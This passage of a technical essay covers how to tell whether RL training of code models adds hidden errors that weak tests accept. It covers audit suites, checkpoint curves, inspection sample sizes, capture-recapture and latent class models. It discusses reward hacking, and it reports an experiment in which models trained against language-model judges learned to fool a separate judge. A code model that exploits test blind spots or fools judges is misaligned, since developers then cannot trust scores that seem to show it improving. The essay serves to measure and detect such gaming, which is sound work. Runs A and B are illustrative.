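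MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, extends this idea to whole programs. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*, models must recreate 25 existing programs without seeing their source code, and the outputs must match exactly. The original program's output can't be wrong, because the task is to imitate it. But the test inputs can still fail to reveal differences between the original and the copy, and the models may have seen the original code in training. Long tasks are also expensive to run. A single attempt at one of the largest took 19 days and cost $2,600.

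In most tasks, the reference program can be wrong. Several references help because their disagreements show which inputs to check. If one of three references uses the strict comparison, they will disagree on a touching pair, but if all three use it, the evaluation will reject the correct program. The N-version experiments suggest that programs agree on a wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

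Ray applied differential testing to verifiers, running a faulty version and a stricter one on the same outputs and examining where they disagreed. For simple code tasks, the faulty verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return its answer instead of printing it reduced this to 26, and hidden tests reduced it to zero. The zero applies only to the kinds of mistakes Ray generated. In a separate check, the strict verifier rejected all 16 wrong programs, but even for programs of the same kind, this result is consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to about 17 percent.

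*Property-based testing* runs a program on many generated inputs and checks that each output has certain general properties. For the interval problem, the output must cover exactly the same points as the input, and no two output intervals may overlap or touch. These checks don't require an expected answer for each list. *Fuzzing* also runs a program on many random or altered inputs, but often checks only for crashes. The strict program never crashes, so fuzzing needs a property or a reference program to expose its error.

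The choice of generator then matters a lot. If endpoints range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10,000, the intervals touch in about a quarter of two-interval lists, so fifty random lists would almost certainly include a touching pair. Using the smaller range takes no extra computation, but somebody has to realise that it makes touching intervals more likely.

Tests that check properties don't need expected outputs, but they depend on whoever states the properties. If the tester requires only that output intervals don't overlap, and doesn't count touching intervals as overlapping, the strict program passes every test. Much of AuraForge's advantage over the maintainers' tests came from stating properties well. Its tests for markdownify required only that a short malicious input produce fewer than 1,000 characters of output, which all four safe solutions did. A program that printed nothing would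 also pass, so this check works only alongside tests of what the program should do.

### Proofs certify the formal statement

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a formal statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a proof that the program does it. This eliminates gaps caused by the choice of test inputs, but it doesn't catch errors in the formal statement itself.

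For the interval problem, let the output intervals in sorted order be [*s*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>1</sub>], [*s*<sub>2</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>] and so on. A correct statement requires the output to cover the same points as the input and also requires

$$e_i < s_{i+1}$$

for every neighbouring pair. The strict program returns [1,2] and [2,3] for the touching pair, and 2 is not less than 2, so no valid proof can exist. If the author writes ≤ instead of <, both the correct program and the strict one satisfy the statement, and Lean would accept a proof for either. The same one-character mistake has moved from the program to its specification.

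Such mistakes occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some statements were trivially true, which inflated scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowered them.

The time needed to write formal proofs is falling quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* adds that 1,000 agents worked on it and an earlier attempt with another model took 11 days. But the theorem has a short statement that mathematicians agree on. Many software tasks start from a vague request, and turning that request into the right formal statement may become harder than proving that the code satisfies it. If the model that writes the code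 also writes the statement, a misreading of the task can affect both.

### Review by maintainers

People who maintain a project can notice errors that no one thought to test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would not merge about half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that had passed the tests. The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

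The maintainers also reviewed human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. After METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the rate at which maintainers would merge the agents' patches was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

That gap includes more than errors the tests missed, because maintainers also rejected patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The Decoder reports that a meaningful portion of the rejections were for basic functional errors, but gives no percentage. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback.

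How the gap changes over time is more relevant to benchmark gains than its size. Measured by maintainers' decisions, the models improved about 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than when measured by benchmark scores, though this estimate is less certain. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both the pass rate and the number of functional errors that maintainers found rose. This is consistent with a growing share of passing patches having hidden errors. But the number of errors could also have risen because more patches passed, with the share unchanged, and the study can't link the errors to training tests.

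FrontierCode turns maintainers' judgement into fixed criteria. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes hidden tests and a scoring guide that cover behaviour, regressions, style and project conventions. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Version 2.0, from October 2026, adds requirements that a careful programmer should infer from the code, such as fixing every copy of a bug when the request mentions only one.

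Cognition found that in 80 percent of the tasks, the final reference solution differed from the change the project had originally merged. Reviews of the merged changes often found unusual cases that the code handled badly, and one change had a security flaw. Not every difference corrects an error, but these findings are a good reason to avoid SWE-bench's default assumption that merged code is correct.

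Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest reported score on FrontierCode 2.0, at 49.1 percent, according to Newsbricks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 and Fable 5.1 32.4. These scores are weighted totals that include design and style, so they don't measure the share of correct programs. Subtracting them from scores on another benchmark wouldn't give an estimate of hidden errors either, because the tasks are different. Such an estimate would require running the same programs through both evaluations.

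Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the first version's false-positive rate is 81 percent lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. If SWE-Bench Pro accepted 20 percent of wrong solutions, FrontierCode would accept about 4 percent. The relative figure doesn't give the actual rate or describe the particular errors that a coder's training tests accept. Human review doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since OpenAI found broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. At 40 hours per task, the first version's 150 tasks would have taken about 6,000 hours, far too many for routine checks during training.

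### The interval error under each evaluation

Each kind of evaluation can catch the strict comparison, and each can miss it.

| Evaluation | Rejects the strict program if | Accepts it if |
|---|---|---|
| Official online judge | its tests isolate a touching pair, as an example in the LeetCode exercise does | no test isolates such a pair |
| Suite checked against wrong human submissions | someone submitted this error, and the builder added a test that rejects it | nobody submitted it, or the judge had accepted it |
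| Adversarially strengthened tests | a model changes `<=` to `<` and recognises the result as wrong | the models consider both versions correct |
| Several reference solutions | the inputs include a touching pair, and the references merge it | no input isolates the pair, or the references share the error |
| Property-based testing | endpoints often coincide, and the property forbids touching outputs | the property forbids only overlapping outputs |
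| Machine-checked proof | the statement requires a gap between output intervals | the statement allows them to share an endpoint |
| Maintainer review | the reviewer checks the boundary | the reviewer overlooks it or thinks it is intended |

Property-based testing with small endpoints is probably the most efficient way to catch this error, since it needs only one correct property and a few seconds of computing time. Review by a maintainer would be more useful for an error that depends on unstated conventions, because the property would be hard to write. Using both methods covers more kinds of error than doubling either one, because a reviewer's oversights have little to do with which numbers a generator picks.

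### Measuring independence

No evaluation is fully independent of the training tests. Every evaluator reads the same task description, most have learned from similar code, and an ambiguous sentence can mislead a person, a model and whoever writes a formal statement alike. But judging a benchmark gain doesn't require full independence. An audit suite that shares 40 percent of the training tests' blind spots still catches errors in the other 60 percent. If training adds 10 points of hidden errors spread evenly across all the blind spots, the audit gain will be 6 points smaller than the benchmark gain.

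The condition about even spread matters because an audit that rejects every program with one kind of error and none with another may have an average *d* of 50 percent, yet it will miss all the growth in the second kind. Developers therefore need a rejection rate for each kind of error that training might reward.

Measuring that rate requires programs known to be wrong, and using the evaluation itself to find them would be circular. Developers can instead insert errors into correct programs. For example, they could take 40 that compare endpoints, change `<=` to `<`, confirm that the training tests still accept the changed programs, and run the evaluation on them. If it rejects 36, its *d* for this error is about 90 percent. This method covers only errors that somebody thought to insert, so developers also need to examine wrong programs that the coder produced.

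For those natural errors, the measured rate will tend to be too high, because errors that every available check misses are not counted. AuraForge's comparison is an extreme case, since the labels made the rate 100 percent. Having people examine a random sample of the programs that both suites accept would reduce this bias. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring verifier errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

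## How to measure drift during a training run

Runs A and B ended with the same benchmark score, although run A had added correct programs and run B had added only hidden errors. Developers need two things to tell such runs apart: saved copies of the coder from different points in training, and a set of tests that had no influence on that training. Most of this work is record keeping, but some of it must be done before the first update.

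### Scoring each checkpoint with four verifiers

The developers first choose evaluation problems that the coder won't train on and build an audit suite for them. They then freeze the problems, the audit suite, the sampling settings and the planned comparison so that they can't adjust the audit after seeing where the coder fails. Zhang, for example, fixed the split between training and evaluation problems before the first run.

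During training, they save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the coder's parameters, at regular intervals. If a tester trains alongside the coder, or a selector determines the reward, they save those too. Once training has ended, each checkpoint writes programs for the evaluation problems, and four verifiers judge the same programs:

- the current training tests, which the tester from that checkpoint writes for the evaluation problems
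- the step-0 training tests, which the untrained tester wrote for the same problems
- the benchmark tests
- the audit suite

With a fixed tester, the current and step-0 training tests are the same, so three verifiers are enough.

Using the same programs for every verifier makes the comparison much more precise. With 1,000 independent programs per checkpoint, the growth in the difference between run B's benchmark and audit scores would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Sampling separate programs for each verifier would raise the standard error to about 3.1 points.

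Scoring many checkpoints is feasible. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) measured 19 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, from step 0 to step 1,950. Each checkpoint attempted the 542 problems of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ four times, producing 2,168 programs per checkpoint. Scores fluctuate more when the evaluation set is smaller. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares the training reward with the share of held-out tasks that the model proved correct, measured every five steps. The smallest held-out set had 58 tasks, so a single task moved the score by 1.7 percentage points.

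A *control arm* helps show whether the training tests caused a change. This second run uses the same starting model, problems and number of updates as the main run, but takes its reward from trusted tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) matched its runs this way, so extra training can't explain why a richer reward raised pass@1 from 39.6 to 43.0 percent. If the gap between benchmark and audit scores grows by 8 points in the main run and by 3 in the control arm, the training tests account for about 5 points of that growth. The trusted tests must be separate from the audit suite, or the control arm would train on the audit.

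Developers should also sample the untrained model on the same problems, to see which errors existed before training. These samples have to go through the same filter as the trained model's programs. Without a filter, Zhang's untrained models produced the characteristic errors less often than the trained models on all 11 exercises, which suggested that training had made these errors more common. The filtered comparison described earlier suggested the opposite.

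### Reading the four curves

Each verifier gives one acceptance rate per checkpoint, and the combination of the four curves narrows down what happened.

| Current training tests | Step-0 training tests | Benchmark | Audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | rises | rises | More correct programs, as in run A, or errors that all four verifiers accept |
| rises | rises | rises | almost flat | A blind spot that the training tests and benchmark share, as in run B |
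| rises | rises | flat | flat | Errors that only the training tests accept |
| rises | flat | flat | flat | A tester that has become more lenient |
| flat | rises | rises | rises | More correct programs, judged by a tester that has become stricter |

The last row shows why the training reward is a poor measure of progress when the tester changes. The reward can stay flat while the coder improves if the tests get harder at the same rate. The step-0 tests provide a fixed point of comparison, although the coder can still drift towards errors that they miss.

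Ray summarises this kind of divergence with the *reward–correctness gap*, the average reward minus the share of outputs that a stricter verifier accepts. At checkpoint *t*, with the audit suite as the stricter verifier, the gap is

$$G_t = R_t - A_t$$

where *R* is the average reward and *A* is the audit score. In one of Ray's experiments, a search for arithmetic answers that a faulty verifier would accept reached an average reward of 0.967, while the strict verifier accepted only 15.4 percent of the answers. The gap was about 0.81. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, the gap was zero.

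Replacing *R* with the benchmark score *M* gives the corresponding gap for the benchmark. In run B it doubles.

| Run B | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Audit score | 52 | 54 | +2 |
| Gap between them | 8 | 16 | +8 |
| Hidden-error share, *H* | 10 | 20 | +10 |

The gap is smaller than *H* because the audit suite catches only 80 percent of the hidden errors. If the suite missed all the new hidden errors, the gap would stay at 8, as it does in run A, which has no new hidden errors. A growing gap is therefore stronger evidence of drift than a constant gap is of no drift.

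### Other reasons for a growing gap

The gap between benchmark and audit scores can grow without drift if the audit uses different, harder problems. The coder may have improved on moderately difficult problems and still solve none of the audit's. Zhang's data show a similar floor effect. In the group of held-out exercises where the weak tests were most often wrong, the untrained model never solved 17 of the 20, so the two arms had almost no room to differ. Running the benchmark and audit tests on the same programs rules out a difference in problem difficulty as the explanation.

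The gap can also grow without new errors if the coder starts to return valid answers in a form that the audit rejects. Evaluators can check for this by inspecting programs that pass the benchmark but fail the audit. As Zhang's disputed programs showed, the raw gap can greatly overstate *H*.

Better formatting alone can also raise scores. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), rewarding a model only for the correct output format raised its HumanEval score, but the improvement didn't carry over to LiveCodeBench. If a coder stops wrapping its programs in text that the test harness can't read, more of them pass and all four curves rise together, though the coder is no better at solving problems. Counting unreadable outputs and syntax errors separately at each checkpoint would show this, as would a control run that rewards only formatting.

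### Estimating hidden errors by inspection

To estimate *H* directly, researchers can inspect a random sample of programs that passed the benchmark and multiply the benchmark score by *w*, the share of the sample that is wrong. In run B, *w* rises from 10/60, or 16.7 percent, to 20/70, or 28.6 percent. In run A, *w* falls from 16.7 to 14.3 percent because the number of correct programs grows while *H* stays at 10. Papers should therefore report both *w* and *H*.

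The inspectors shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote a program, since they might look harder for errors in later ones. They also need written rules for what counts as wrong. In Zhang's first blind check of 24 disputed programs, 8 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the test suites. In a replacement check, further evidence overturned the verdicts on 6 of the 20 programs labelled wrong. Zhang then classified every disputed program under written rules, and revisions to those rules lowered the estimate, as described earlier.

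The number of programs to inspect depends on the question. If inspectors find no errors among *n* independent programs, the 95 percent upper bound on the share that is wrong is about 3/*n*. With 300 programs, the bound is about 1 percent. This assumes that inspectors notice every error. If they notice only 70 percent, the bound rises to about 1.4 percent.

Detecting a change takes more programs. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of wrong programs at two checkpoints and *p̄* their average. For a two-sided 5 percent test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each checkpoint needs about

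$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

programs. Distinguishing 10 from 15 percent takes 686 programs per checkpoint. The larger change in run B, from 16.7 to 28.6 percent, takes only about 193.

These numbers assume independent programs, but several programs for the same problem often contain the same error. The *design effect*, which is the denominator in the earlier formula for correlated tests, says how many times larger a sample must be to compensate:

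$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of programs per problem and ρ is the correlation between programs for the same problem.

Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between answer checkers' failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though differences in difficulty may explain part of it. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.2. The table shows how many programs it takes to distinguish 10 from 15 percent.

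| Programs per problem | Correlation | Design effect | Programs per checkpoint | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 686 | 686 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 2.4 | about 1,650 | about 206 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 4.71 | about 3,230 | about 404 |

When inspecting programs takes most of the effort, the best sample has one program from each of many problems. With 164 problems and a correlation of 0.53 between programs for the same problem, an unlimited number of programs gives only as much information as about 309 independent ones. Using the same problems at both checkpoints somewhat reduces the sample needed, because differences between problems partly cancel.

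Zhang's results suggest that clustering in code can be severe. If the 2,821 disputed programs were independent, the margin of error for the share that was wrong would be about 1.8 points. Allowing for clustering by exercise widens it to about 12 points, so the programs gave only about as much precision as 66 independent ones would have.

### Estimating missed errors from overlap

Inspection is slow, so evaluators might try to estimate the missed errors from the overlap between two audit suites. *Capture–recapture* does this with a method from ecology. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If most of the second group is already marked, the population is probably not much larger than the number they have seen.

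Suppose evaluators run a property-based suite and a set of human-written tests on programs that passed the benchmark. The property suite rejects 60 wrong programs, the human tests reject 50, and 40 programs fail both. The property suite therefore caught 40 of the 50 errors that the human tests found, or 80 percent. If it catches 80 percent of all the errors, there must be 60/0.8 = 75 wrong programs. In general,

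$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m_{12}}$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers that each suite rejects and *m*<sub>12</sub> is the number that both reject. The suites rejected 70 different programs between them, so the estimate is that they missed 5.

Now suppose that there were really 100 wrong programs and the suites missed 30. The evaluators would see exactly the same counts.

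| | Human tests reject | Human tests accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Property suite rejects** | 40 | 20 |
| **Property suite accepts** | 10 | 5 estimated, 30 in fact |

This could happen if 25 programs contained an error that neither suite can detect, such as a strict comparison that neither suite's builder thought to test. The other 75 behave as the formula assumes, and both suites miss 5 of them by chance. Capture–recapture estimates those 5 well but leaves out the 25 in the shared blind spot. If training added another 25 programs with undetectable errors, the estimate would not change.

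The estimate can also be too high, either because each suite is good at finding what the other misses or because a suite rejects correct programs. If 10 of the 20 programs that only the property suite rejected were correct, the estimate should have been 62.5 instead of 75. Evaluators should therefore inspect the rejected programs before applying the formula.

Software engineers have used this method for decades. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace it to a 1972 proposal to insert artificial errors into a program and measure what share of them testers find. Critics later objected that artificial errors are much easier to find than natural ones. The same problem can make an audit suite look too good when developers measure it on errors they inserted themselves. In 1973, another researcher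 instead used the overlap between the errors two testers found. According to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, the method was first applied in 1992 to software inspections, in which people read documents or code to find faults.

Briand and colleagues tested it on eight requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects. They estimated the total number of defects using every possible group of two to six inspectors. Most estimates were too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the most dependable method underestimated the total by a median of 27 percent. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. This version helps with rare errors, but it can't reveal an error that no inspector could have found.

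In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the estimates were too low, and improved them with a correction based on experience. For code models, such a correction would have to come from earlier runs in which people had inspected the programs. It would fail if the new run encouraged a different kind of error.

A third suite helps detect dependence between the first two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources because the dependence between two sources can be assessed only with another one. But if all three suites share a blind spot, the data will still look complete.

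### Lessons from imperfect medical tests

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a new test for a disease without a perfect test to compare it with. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on ways to do this. They advise against the common shortcut of giving an additional test only to patients whose earlier results disagree, because it biases the estimates.

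The equivalent for code is to inspect only programs on which the benchmark and the audit disagree. At the end of run B, this would find the 16 points of wrong programs that only the audit rejects but miss the 4 points that pass both suites. If the audit had missed all the new errors, 12 points of wrong programs would pass both. Inspecting 100 random programs that passed both would distinguish these cases fairly well, since about 7 would be wrong in the first case and 19 in the second.

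*Latent class models* require no inspection. They treat the true state, such as disease or a wrong program, as unknown and estimate it together with the accuracy of each test. One version, by Hui and Walter, needs only two tests and two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions of this version: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors are independent once the true state is known.

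Run B breaks all three of this method's assumptions if the two populations are checkpoints from the start and end of training. At each checkpoint, half of the programs are wrong, so the populations have the same error rate. The benchmark catches 80 percent of the wrong programs at the start and 60 percent at the end, and that decline is the drift the evaluators want to measure. The benchmark also accepts every wrong program that the audit accepts, so the two suites' mistakes are not independent.

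More complex models allow for dependence between tests, but the data often can't show which model is right. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different kinds of dependence fitted the results equally well but gave different estimates of accuracy. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) compared models on simulated data with known true answers. Models that included the correct dependence did much better than models that assumed independence, though the results still varied. Models that had to estimate the dependence from the data did reasonably well only in simple cases.

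For code, evaluators usually don't know which suites share which blind spots, so these models can't replace inspection. But evaluators can use them to test how much an estimate of *H* depends on the assumed overlap.

### When the audit becomes part of training

An audit suite loses its value if developers use it to choose which checkpoint to keep. They may be tempted to, because performance often rises and falls during training. For example, the reward in *RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write faster programs, peaked late and then declined, so the choice of checkpoint mattered.

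The highest audit score among several checkpoints tends to be too high, because picking the highest favors scores raised by chance. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Scoring newly sampled programs from the chosen checkpoint removes this bias.

Choosing checkpoints by audit score can also favor hidden errors, and new samples don't prevent this. Suppose half of each checkpoint's programs are correct, but the audit also accepts wrong programs that make up 4 percent of one checkpoint's output and 12 percent of the other's. The audit scores are 54 and 62 percent, so developers who keep the higher-scoring checkpoint choose the one with more hidden errors. If they repeat this over several runs, the audit's blind spots influence the final model much as those of a training test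 would. The same happens if they repair the training tests after looking at audit failures. The repair may be worthwhile, but they then need new audit tests for errors they haven't seen.

Using a separate *development suite* to choose checkpoints and decide when to stop runs avoids most of this. The developers keep the audit suite sealed until they have finished training and chosen a model. They can then safely score every saved checkpoint on it, because the results can no longer affect the run. If they find a wrong expected output in the audit suite, they should correct it, rescore every checkpoint in both arms, and report the scores from before and after the correction.

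A sealed audit can still miss the errors that training adds. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against one set of language-model judges also learned to fool a separate judge meant to represent the true standard. A test suite can fail in the same way if it shares the training tests' blind spots.

### What a paper should report

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting verifier error rates at the start and end of training, a trusted reward beside the training reward, and both the final and the best checkpoint. They also recommend reporting results by problem, because averages can hide losses. In one set of experiments with self-generated rewards, pass@1 stayed level or rose even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent.

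A short table could hold the minimum needed to support a claim that a coder has improved. The example uses run B, with a sample of 300 passing programs at each checkpoint, each from a different problem. The figures for the control arm and unreadable outputs are invented.

| What to report | Run B |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score at the start and end | 60%, 70% |
| Audit score for the same programs | 52%, 54% |
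| Wrong programs in a random sample of benchmark passes | 50 of 300, 86 of 300 |
| Estimated *H*, with 95 percent interval | 10 points (7.5 to 12.5), 20 points (16.5 to 23.6) |
| Share of known hidden errors that the audit rejects, by kind of error | 80% for each kind |
| Growth of the gap in the control arm | 1 point |
| Unreadable outputs at the start and end | 2%, 2% |
| Uses of the audit before the final choice of model | none |

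Few groups will be able to afford a control arm for every large run. Inspecting sampled programs is the most useful addition to a benchmark score, because it requires neither a second training run nor an audit suite. At ten minutes per program, inspecting 600 programs would take 100 hours.
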